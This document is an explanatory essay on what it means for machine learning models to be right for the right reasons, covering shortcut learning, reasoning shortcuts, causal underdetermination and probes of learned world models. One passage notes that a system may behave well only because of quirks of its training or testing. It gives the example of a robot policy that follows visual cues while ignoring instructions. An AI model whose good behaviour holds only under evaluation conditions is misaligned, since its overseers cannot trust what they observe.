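# Being Right for the Right Reasons When No One Knows the True Mechanism

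## What it means to be right for the right reasons

A machine learning model is right for the right reasons when its answers are correct and it bases them on something relevant to the question rather than on a coincidence in its data. For a task that people understand, such as arithmetic, they can compare the model's method with the correct one. But scientists also use models to predict things whose causes nobody knows, and it is much less clear what being right for the right reasons requires in those cases.

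### Training, features and shortcuts

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers collect examples, each pairing an input (say, a chest X-ray) with a label that gives the correct answer (pneumonia or no pneumonia). The model produces an answer for each input, a formula called the loss measures how far the answers are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. After many rounds, the answers mostly match the labels. What the model predicts is called the target, and a feature is any property of the input that the model can use to predict the target. The mechanism is the process in the world that produces the target, here an infection in the lungs.

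This procedure doesn't specify which features to use. A label records that a patient has pneumonia, but not the evidence for the diagnosis. Tao and Shokri (2025) point out in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that a model can therefore learn any rule that maps the data to the labels. Some of those rules rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but stops doing so in conditions that matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a pneumonia model that relied on X-ray markers that differed between hospitals and happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that some COVID-19 models performed equally well when researchers covered the lungs in the X-rays.

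Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the tests that explained the performance. He compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. In tests with numbers on cards, he was right 8% of the time when nobody present knew the answer and 98% of the time when the questioner did.

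Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but only twice in 35 attempts when he certainly could not. His cue was a tiny movement of the questioner's head. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking, and jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. This cue almost never failed at ordinary exhibitions, because questioners usually knew the answers, so counting correct answers there would never have exposed it. Pfungst had to create a situation in which Hans could not use the head movement to find the right answer.

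Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, created a machine-learning version of the same situation. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and added a small gray square to a corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25*y* for a digit *y*, so a 0 had a shade of 255 and a 9 had a shade of 30. In the test images, the shade was random. Adding the squares raised their neural network's accuracy on the training images from 98% to 99.6% but lowered its accuracy on the test images from 96% to 55%.

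This paper also brought the phrase into machine learning. Ross and colleagues called a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. To be right for the right reasons, a model must also have learned rules that "generalize well", meaning they work on new data, and that agree with what experts know about the subject. They also proposed a training penalty that discourages a model from using features that experts have marked as irrelevant.

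*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, but *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a usable one. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but once the model is in use, it adds nothing to what the core part provides. A model that relies on the spurious part has taken a shortcut. A feature is therefore a shortcut only relative to the conditions of training and of later use. For example, the gray squares would have been an excellent feature if they had kept their code in the test images.

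Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, care whether a system is right for the right reasons because they have to judge its behaviour in one set of conditions and then depend on it in another. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a simple case, a robot controlled by a program that receives camera images and an instruction in words. If each task in training comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, the program can follow the cue, ignore the instruction, and still make the robot do the right thing. The difference shows only when experimenters pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another. More generally, a system that behaves well because of something peculiar to its training or testing may behave differently when that peculiarity is gone.

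### When people know the mechanism

The clearest cases come from neurosymbolic models, which combine a neural network with a fixed set of logical rules. In a standard exercise, the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The network assigns a digit to each image, a rule adds the two digits, and training compares only the total with the label, without labels for the individual digits.

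In *Right for the Right Reasons*, which reuses the title of the 2017 paper, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) show how a network can produce correct totals while misreading the numbers it adds. Suppose the training pairs are all either 0 with 6 or 2 with 8. A network that reads both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, will always produce the correct totals of 6 and 10.

Adding more pairs does not always rule out the faulty reading. Andolfi and Giunchiglia ran experiments on a version of the exercise called MNIST-EvenOdd, in which the even digits also appear as 4 with 6 and 4 with 8. The faulty reading still gives the right totals if the network reads every 4 as a 7, since 7 + 3 = 10 and 7 + 5 = 12. If *t* is the digit that the network assigns to images of a 6, it must read 0 as 6 − *t*, 4 as 10 − *t*, 8 as 2 + *t* and 2 as 8 − *t* to get all four totals right. Any *t* from 1 to 6 keeps these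 values between 0 and 9, so six ways of reading the even digits fit the labels, and only *t* = 6 is correct. The other five fail on some new pairs. With *t* = 3, for example, the network reads 0 as 3 and 2 as 5, so it gives their total as 8 instead of 2.

Real networks do end up in this position. On MNIST-EvenOdd, one standard method averaged 99% accuracy on the sums but only about 8% on the digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia then supplied one labelled image of each digit and changed the network to classify new images by their similarity to the labelled ones. Digit accuracy rose to 98% and sum accuracy was 97%, so a comparison based only on the sums would slightly favour the first model, which misread nearly all the digits.

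They call this failure a reasoning shortcut, and their formal definition has two halves:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta,\mathcal{D},K)=\max_{\theta'}\mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'},\mathcal{D},K)\quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C\mid X)\neq p^*(G\mid X)$$

In the first half, 𝓛 measures how much probability the model, with parameters θ, gives to the correct labels in the training data 𝒟 under the rule *K* (here, that the label is the sum of the digits). The equation means that no other parameters would fit the labels better. In the second half, *X* stands for the images, *C* for the digits the model assigns to them, and *G* for the true digits. The inequality means that the model's assignments differ from the true ones.

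Anyone with the training data can check the first half. Checking the second half requires the ground truth, because it compares the model with that truth. Andolfi and Giunchiglia could report the figure of 8% because MNIST includes a label for every digit, which they had withheld from the network.

Such an error can matter even if the final answers are correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, discuss a driving task in which the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will stop at all the right moments, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. They say the confusion is not a problem for someone who needs only correct decisions under that rule. But if the same network is put in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency,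 it will drive on in an emergency when there are people in the road. Even in the original task, the network's explanations are wrong, because it identifies a person as a red light.

### When nobody knows it

Now suppose the digits belong to a lost script. Archaeologists have thousands of tablets with two signs on each, and a ledger, in a language they can read, that gives the total for every tablet. They could train the same kind of network on the tablets and totals, and it might predict the totals of newly found tablets almost perfectly even if it had misread the signs. The definition of a reasoning shortcut still applies, and its second half is either true or false, because the scribes meant something by each sign. But nobody can check it, because nobody knows those meanings, which are the right-hand side of the inequality.

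A scientist who uses a model to study a poorly understood disease faces much the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning for scientific discovery, describes it as a set of mechanisms that are all compatible with the same observations. It argues that researchers need the right kind of data, or firm outside constraints such as conservation laws, to narrow the set, rather than simply more data. Ross and colleagues had already conceded that people sometimes do not know the "right reasons". They suggested training several accurate models that use different features and letting an expert pick the best, but the expert still needs a basis for choosing.

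Part of the trouble is that the phrase runs together three questions:

- What does the model rely on?
- Is that reliance dependable?
- Does it match the process in the world?

A model can make accurate predictions for the wrong reasons, as in a medical case that Ross and colleagues cite. A model trained on hospital records predicted which pneumonia patients would be readmitted, and it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them better care from the start.

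An engineer could find out what this model relied on by changing the entry for asthma in a patient's record and seeing how the prediction changed. This requires access to the model but no medical knowledge. Whether asthma was a reliable predictor depended on the conditions in which the model was used. The pattern in the records was real, and it would probably have continued as long as hospitals kept treating such patients the same way. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that produced the pattern.

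The model was wrong about the process in the world if anyone took it to mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Doctors could recognize the error because they already knew that asthma doesn't have this effect. Measuring the model's accuracy could not have revealed the error, since a model can predict well without matching the process. The 2017 definition covers the last two questions together. "Generalize well" is about dependability, and agreement with experts is used as a substitute for a match with the world, which is reasonable as long as the experts are right.

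A question can have a single answer even if no one knows it. The meaning of a sign in the lost script is unknown but well defined, and finding a bilingual tablet could settle it. The theory of reasoning shortcuts likewise assumes that the input has a true reading. Under that assumption, Marconato and colleagues prove that when different readings lead to the same label, even unlimited data of that kind may fail to single out the true one.

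Suppose instead that someone asks which of the two signs on a tablet is responsible for the total being 9. If the signs are a 4 and a 5, both were needed, and no discovery will reveal that it was really the 5. The question has to be reworded before it can have an answer. Questions about dependability can also be incomplete, with no answer until someone names the conditions. People who confuse an incomplete question with an unknown fact may give up on a fact that is only out of reach for now, or keep collecting data when they first need to decide what they are asking.

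Without a ground truth to compare the model with, people need another criterion for deciding which reasons for a correct prediction count as right. There are four main candidates. The causal criterion requires the model to rely on features that help cause the target. The counterfactual criterion requires the prediction to change as the target would have changed if things had been different. The human agreement criterion requires the model's reasons to be ones that people who know the subject would accept. The last criterion, sameness with trusted cases, requires the model to reach its new answer by the same internal process it uses in cases where people already have grounds to trust it.

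## Why accuracy and a faithful explanation do not reveal the mechanism

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that scientists cannot infer that the features a model relies on produce the target in the world, however accurate the model and however good the explanation. Researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics already use models in roughly this way. They train a model until it predicts accurately, use an explanation method to find out which features it relies on, and conclude that those features produce the target. If that conclusion followed, scientists might not need a criterion for being right for the right reasons.

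The phenomenon, *f*, is the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. Training produces a model, *h*, that approximates *f*. An explanation method then produces *g*, a description of *h*, such as a map of the image regions that most affected a diagnosis.

Scientists check the two links of this chain separately. They check reliability, which is how well a model's predictions match what happens, by comparing the outputs of *h* with real outcomes. They check faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what the model computes, by comparing *g* with *h*. Neither check uses the structure of *f*, the causes and steps by which the world produces the outcomes. Even a complete account of a network's internal circuits would help scientists understand only the network, not whether anything similar happens in a patient's lungs.

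### Three cases

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, starting with the easiest to detect. Researchers used explanation maps to show that networks diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. A test confirmed this: swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. But the maps highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy area of lung. People could tell that relying on the marker was a mistake only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

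Testing at new hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can reach. One model detects the disease and another detects the posture. Both make the same predictions for every available patient, so researchers cannot use test results to tell the models apart, even if they add another hospital with the same pattern.

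A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no such patient appears. Researchers would have to edit an image to add the disease without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Both approaches require knowledge about the disease or about hospitals that neither the model nor its explanation provides.

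The last case involves no shortcut. Suppose a colony of cells adds one cell on the first day, two on the second, three on the third and so on. One model predicts its size after *n* days by adding the numbers from 1 to *n*, and another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both are always right. A faithful explanation of the first model also describes how the colony grows, but a faithful explanation of the second describes a multiplication and a halving that don't happen in the colony. Scientists who had only one of these models, and knew nothing else about the colony, could not tell whether its calculation matched the way the colony grows. If they trusted the explanation and it was true of the colony, Oh and Jin would say they had been lucky.

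One way around this is to allow only models whose parts correspond to the causes in the world, so that a faithful explanation will describe those causes. Oh and Jin agree, but point out that the engineers must already have known the causes, so the explanation contains only what they put in. The constraint also guarantees a match only for the parts it covers. A model that has to diagnose a disease through lung damage cannot use posture instead, but it may still calculate the damage in a way that resembles nothing in the body. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that ordinary deep networks do not meet philosophers' conditions for representing their subject, but that design constraints taken from a theory can supply what is missing.

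### Identical data, different mechanisms

Philosophers call the underlying problem underdetermination, the situation in which several different mechanisms fit the same data equally well. Two variables are enough to produce it. Let *X* be the level of a protein in a patient's blood and *Y* the severity of a disease, both scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), with a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps the protein causes the disease:

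$$Y = 0.8X + 0.6E$$

Here *E* is random variation, also standard normal and independent of *X*. Or perhaps the disease causes the protein:

$$X = 0.8Y + 0.6E'$$

where *E′* is independent of *Y*. In both cases the variable on the left has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the correlation is 0.8. For jointly normal variables, the means, variances and correlation determine the whole distribution, so the two mechanisms generate identical data. A hidden cause that affects both variables could generate the same data too.

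Under all of these mechanisms, the best prediction of *Y* from *X* is 0.8*X*. A model that computes it is as reliable as any model of these data can be, and a faithful explanation is trivial, since the model performs one multiplication. The mechanisms disagree only about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. Suppose doctors inject the protein until *X* is 2:

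| Mechanism | Expected *Y* if doctors observe *X* = 2 | Expected *Y* if doctors set *X* to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *X* causes *Y* | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| *Y* causes *X* | 1.6 | 0 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1.6 | 0 |

Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, notes that with only two variables, tests of statistical independence cannot settle the direction of causation unless someone changes one of the variables. With more variables, such tests can settle some directions but often not all. Other methods always return a complete causal diagram, but it may be wrong. In one experiment Buijsman describes, a method drew one arrow correctly in 54 of 100 runs and backwards in 35.

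*Position* proves that more data of the same kind cannot help answer the question about the injection. Consider any procedure that uses the data to choose between the answers 1.6 and 0. The data have the same distribution whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*, so the procedure returns 1.6 with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It is wrong with probability *p* if *Y* causes *X*, and with probability 1 − *p* if *X* causes *Y*. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, however many patients there are.

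The paper's historical example is miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells and stagnant water predicted outbreaks, and sanitary reforms based on the theory often improved health. But sewage also carries germs, so the same observations fitted both miasma and germ theory. Scientists could not have decided between them by collecting more records of smells and deaths. They decided by comparing people who drank from different water sources, and later by growing microbes in laboratories.

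*Position* also simulates Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, the offspring were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and flips two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, each giving the more common trait three-quarters of the time. If a hybrid is instead crossed with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, but the coin rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

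The simulation included 60 small neural networks trained only on crosses between hybrids. Their predictions for a cross with a wrinkled green plant varied, even among networks that predicted the familiar crosses about equally well. Good predictors can therefore differ on a case outside their training data. On average, the more accurate networks put the chance of round yellow offspring at nearly a half. Networks trained on several kinds of cross, labeled by type, put it at 0.26 on average, and their predictions varied about a third as much. Their training data also included examples of the cross being tested, so the comparison does not show how much the labels contributed.

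The paper agrees that better data can help if they come from new environments, interventions or more direct measurements. It also considers training many models and checking how much they disagree. This measures uncertainty about predictions, but in the protein example every good model would predict 0.8*X*, so their agreement would provide no evidence about the injection.

Simplicity is a more serious candidate, because scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories. *Position* treats this preference as an assumption that researchers should state, along with the alternatives it excludes and what would prove it wrong. In the protein example, simplicity cannot decide between "*X* causes *Y*" and "*Y* causes *X*", which are equally simple. Both are also simpler than a hidden common cause, which may be the true explanation.

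### What a candidate explanation is worth

An explanation can still usefully suggest what the mechanism might be. Philosophers distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which identifies something that could produce a phenomenon, from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does produce it. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This showed that mild individual preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not that they had done so anywhere. Researchers found limited evidence of that only years later, by studying real populations.

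Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's opacity does. She compares three equally opaque networks. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is little evidence of the disease. This suggests that the model's predictions partly depended on doctors' decisions to order tests.

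The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers offered its accuracy as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. So although it could predict well from faces, its accuracy was not evidence for the theory.

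*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), published two years before the paper with Jin, defends explanations as a source of hypotheses. Its main example is a study of type 2 diabetes that trained models on images of pancreas tissue. The best model relied more on other cell types and nerve structures than on beta cells, the insulin-producing cells that most accounts of the disease emphasize. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that fat cells lay closer to the islets, the clusters that contain the beta cells, in people with diabetes. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

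This was a real discovery, but the evidence for it came from measuring tissue, and the model only pointed researchers to where to look. The further idea that fat cells send signals that impair the islets remains a how-possibly explanation until someone tests it. Oh's two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. The earlier one required researchers to test what an explanation suggests. The later one adds that even a candidate hypothesis needs some outside support, from existing theory, better-understood systems or the prospect of a test, because researchers cannot tell from an explanation alone which features belong to the phenomenon and which are accidents of the training data.

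### A model that predicts orbits

Some philosophers think that accurate prediction is evidence that a theory or model matches the world. According to the "no miracles" argument, the best explanation of why science predicts so well is that its theories are approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that a version applies to AI systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Oh and Jin show that a perfect predictor can have the wrong structure, but they don't show how often this happens. Experiments can help answer that question when the mechanism is known.

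In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary orbits, which Johannes Kepler described as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by the force of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

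To find out whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another when it has few examples. The tester first specifies a world model, a theory that assigns each input *x* a state *φ*(*x*). The tester then creates many small tasks in which the correct answer depends only on the state, briefly trains a copy of the model on each, and examines that copy's answers for other inputs.

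A simpler setting shows how the scoring works. Imagine a token that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put. The moves "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at position 3, so they lead to the same state. Each invented task assigns 0 or 1 to every position at random. If *m̂*<sub>D</sub> is the model after training on a small dataset *D*, the two measures are:

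$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\mid\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)\mid\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big)$$

R-IB measures how often the model gives the same answer to inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures how often it gives different answers to inputs in different states. Both are needed because a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect R-IB score. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top predictions were always legal moves on the line scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB.

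A similar transformer's top predictions in the board game Othello were legal moves 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had learned enough of the board for the task it was trained on.

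A model can have a low R-IB or D-IB score and still have learned something about the state. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored slightly higher on R-IB and much higher on D-IB than one already trained on the game. Yet when both were trained to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the model with earlier Othello training was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

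For the orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues measured how similar the transformer's answers were for pairs of inputs, and compared the results with those of an "oracle" that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

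The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They included two force values from each test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance would differ between those values and the ones to be predicted. Then they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different nonsensical formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which ignores distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same program found Newton's law all five times, so it could have found the law if the transformer had been using it.

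Near-perfect prediction had not produced Newton's mechanics, but this might have been a fault of the design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the transformer and changed three things in a simplified version of the task:

- **Coordinates.** The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. It did so poorly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its internal representation. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous numbers.
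- **Noise.** With continuous numbers, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the model to correct such errors.
- **Memory.** They varied how many past positions the model could use. Newton's laws need only two, since these give the planet's position and approximate velocity.

The third change decided what the model learned. Liu and colleagues tested how well they could read quantities such as the force from the model's internal activity with a linear formula. The model that used two positions was more like Newton's account, because they could read the force almost exactly (*R*² about 0.999) but the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The model that used 100 positions was more like Kepler's, with about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force.

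The Kepler-like model also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have rejected the one that represented the force more precisely. This gives the no miracles argument some support, since planets do move in ellipses and the more accurate model represented that fact. But it did not represent the cause, and Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newton-like model would work in situations very different from its training data. They limited that model's memory to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone studying an unknown process could try the same restriction, but would not know whether it was correct.

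Both experiments also required the researchers to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues had to choose which quantities to read from the network, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe needs a world model specified in advance. For an unexplained disease, the states would have to come from a candidate theory. A high score would mean that the model generalizes as if the theory were true, but the model and the theory could both be wrong. A rival theory that sorted patients into the same states would get the same R-IB and D-IB, because these measures depend only on which inputs share a state. For example, if the state were the values of *X* and *Y*, the scores would be the same whether the protein caused the disease or the disease caused the protein.

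A low score would be ambiguous too, because either the model or the theory could be wrong. Before Newton, some astronomers believed that whirlpools of fluid carried the planets around the sun. If they had used the probe to test whether a model had learned that theory, a model that had learned the law of gravitation perfectly could have failed.

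## Causation as the criterion

Doctors recognized the asthma model's mistake from their knowledge of causes. The causal criterion generalizes this kind of knowledge into a rule that a model is right for the right reasons if the features it uses are causally linked to the target.

The strict version of the rule lets a model use only causes of the target. The loose version lets it use anything causally connected to the target, including the target's effects and features that share a cause with it. If a protein and a disease are correlated, for example, the strict version lets a model predict the disease from the protein only if the protein causes the disease. The loose version also allows this if the disease causes the protein, or if something else causes both.

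### Lava, barometers and barns

The loose version resembles a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in response to Edmund Gettier. In 1963, Gettier had challenged the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones actually owns no Ford and was driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know that it is true.

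Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, argued that Brown's being in Barcelona has no causal connection with Smith's belief. He proposed that a person knows a fact about the world if and only if the fact is causally connected "in an 'appropriate' way" with the person's believing it. Someone who sees solidified lava and infers that a mountain once erupted knows this if the lava came from the eruption. If one person had removed all the lava, and a century later another had put down new lava to make it look as if there had been a volcano, the belief would still be true, but it would not be knowledge.

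Goldman held that a belief can also be knowledge when it and the fact share a cause, even if the fact did not cause the belief. If a man announces on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and then goes, his intention caused both the trip and his listener's belief about it.

A barometer has the same structure. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and helps bring on a storm, but the reading doesn't cause the storm, and pushing the needle down wouldn't start one. Forecasts based on the reading still aren't lucky guesses, so the barometer is a counterexample to the strict version.

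Forecasters can use air pressure only by measuring it, and a measurement is an effect of what it measures. A defender of the strict version therefore can't avoid the problem by replying that the forecaster should use the pressure itself. Taken literally, the strict version would also rule out diagnosing pneumonia from a chest X-ray, because the infection causes the cloudy area in the image. The strict version makes more sense for someone who wants to prevent storms or pneumonia and so needs to know what to change.

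Goldman himself found a serious problem with the loose version. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), he imagined a man called Henry who is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. Unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, which causes his belief in the normal way, so the belief is knowledge under the 1967 theory. Goldman thought most people would disagree, because Henry would have believed the same thing in front of a facade.

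He therefore dropped the requirement of a causal connection with the fact and required instead that the person be able to distinguish the actual situation from relevant alternatives in which the belief would be false. He did not settle which alternatives are relevant. For instance, he asked whether Henry would still know if the only facades were in Sweden. A model's user faces a similar question. A feature can have a causal connection to the target at one hospital and still mislead the model at the next, so the user has to decide which other hospitals matter.

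Goldman's original theory included another requirement that might seem to help, which is that a person who infers a fact from evidence must correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain. In his example, a reporter files a true story, a misprint reverses its meaning, and a reader who overlooks the word "not" believes the truth. The fact caused the belief, but the reader is wrong about how, so the reader doesn't know the fact. Under this condition, someone who used a scanner marker to predict a disease would have to understand why the marker and the disease are correlated.

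But nobody can check such a reconstruction without knowing the causal chain. People dealing with an unexplained disease need a procedure for finding out whether someone has knowledge, but Goldman said explicitly that he was only stating the conditions for having it.

### The hospital example

Suppose a model predicts the severity of a disease, *Y*, from three features. The first, *X*₁, is a cause of the disease, such as exposure to a pollutant. The second, *X*₂, is a symptom. The third, *X*₃, is a marker that a scanner leaves on the image, and it is related to the disease because the hospital sends sicker patients to one particular scanner:

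$$Y=X_1+N_0,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2,\qquad X_3=Y+N_3$$

*X*₁ and the three noise terms are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A real marker would be either present or absent, but treating it as continuous keeps the arithmetic simple. A model's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and *Y*.

With the cause alone, the best prediction is *X*₁. It misses *Y* by *N*₀, so the error is 1. The symptom provides a second estimate of *Y*, which misses by *N*₂. The best way to combine the two is to average them. The average misses by (*N*₂ − *N*₀)/2, which has variance (1 + 1)/4, so the error falls to 1/2. The marker provides a third estimate, whose miss is independent and has the same variance. Averaging all three gives an error of (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1/3.

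Now suppose someone takes the model to a new hospital that sends its sicker patients to the other scanner, so that *X*₃ = −*Y* + *N*₃. The prediction becomes

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+X_3}{3}=\frac{X_1+(Y+N_2)+(-Y+N_3)}{3}=\frac{X_1+N_2+N_3}{3}$$

The symptom and the marker have cancelled each other out. Since *Y* = *X*₁ + *N*₀, the prediction misses by

$$Y-\frac{X_1+N_2+N_3}{3}=\tfrac{2}{3}X_1+N_0-\tfrac{1}{3}N_2-\tfrac{1}{3}N_3$$

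and the error is 4/9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 5/3. Predicting 0 for every patient would give an error of 2, so the model is now only slightly better than one that ignores the patients altogether. The table also includes a hospital that assigns scanners at random, where *X*₃ is only noise.

| Features used | Original hospital | Random routing | Reversed routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cause and symptom | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
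| Cause, symptom and marker | 1/3 | 7/9 | 5/3 |

The strict version allows only the cause, so it excludes both the marker and the symptom. Excluding the symptom doubles the error at every hospital in the table. The loose version allows the symptom but also the marker, because the disease influences which scanner a patient gets, even at the hospital that reverses the routing.

Even with a complete causal diagram, the loose version would not distinguish the symptom from the marker. The diagram would show an arrow from the disease to each, and at the original hospital even the equations for *X*₂ and *X*₃ have the same form. But the body produces the symptom, while the marker comes from a rule that an administrator could change at any time. To know that the marker is a shortcut, people have to know which parts of the mechanism will stay the same.

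How much the marker matters also depends on how often the routing changes. If a fraction *q* of patients go to hospitals with reversed routing and the rest to hospitals like the original, the average error of the three-feature model is 1/3 + 4*q*/3. This is lower than the error with cause and symptom if *q* is below 1/8, and lower than the error with the cause alone if *q* is below 1/2. Even with random routing everywhere, the three-feature model has a lower error than the model with the cause alone, so the strict version reduces error only if the shift is large.

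### Searching for causes across environments

Both versions require knowing what causes what. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduces a method of searching for causes when the mechanism is unknown. It uses data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions.

The method assumes that the relation between the target and its direct causes is the same in every environment, even if the causes themselves vary. If pollution damages lungs in a certain way, it should do so in a clean city as well as in a dirty one. The algorithm, known as invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

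1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the target has the same relation to those features in every environment. In the linear case, this means checking that the coefficients and the size of the remaining errors match.
3. Reject the sets that fail, and return only the features that appear in every remaining set.

If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, the set of actual direct causes survives at least 95% of the time. When it survives, any feature that appears in every surviving set must be a direct cause. The last step therefore limits the chance that the algorithm returns any feature that isn't a direct cause to at most 5%, provided its assumptions hold.

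The hospital example shows how this works. Suppose researchers have plenty of data from the original hospital and from the one with reversed routing. Later they add a third, which routes patients like the original but where exposure to the pollutant varies more, so that *X*₁ has a variance of 4:

| Set of features | Same relation at the first two hospitals? | Same relation at all three? |
|---|---|---|
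| None | Yes | No |
| Cause | Yes | Yes |
| Symptom | Yes | No |
| Cause and symptom | Yes | Yes |
| Any set with the marker | No | No |

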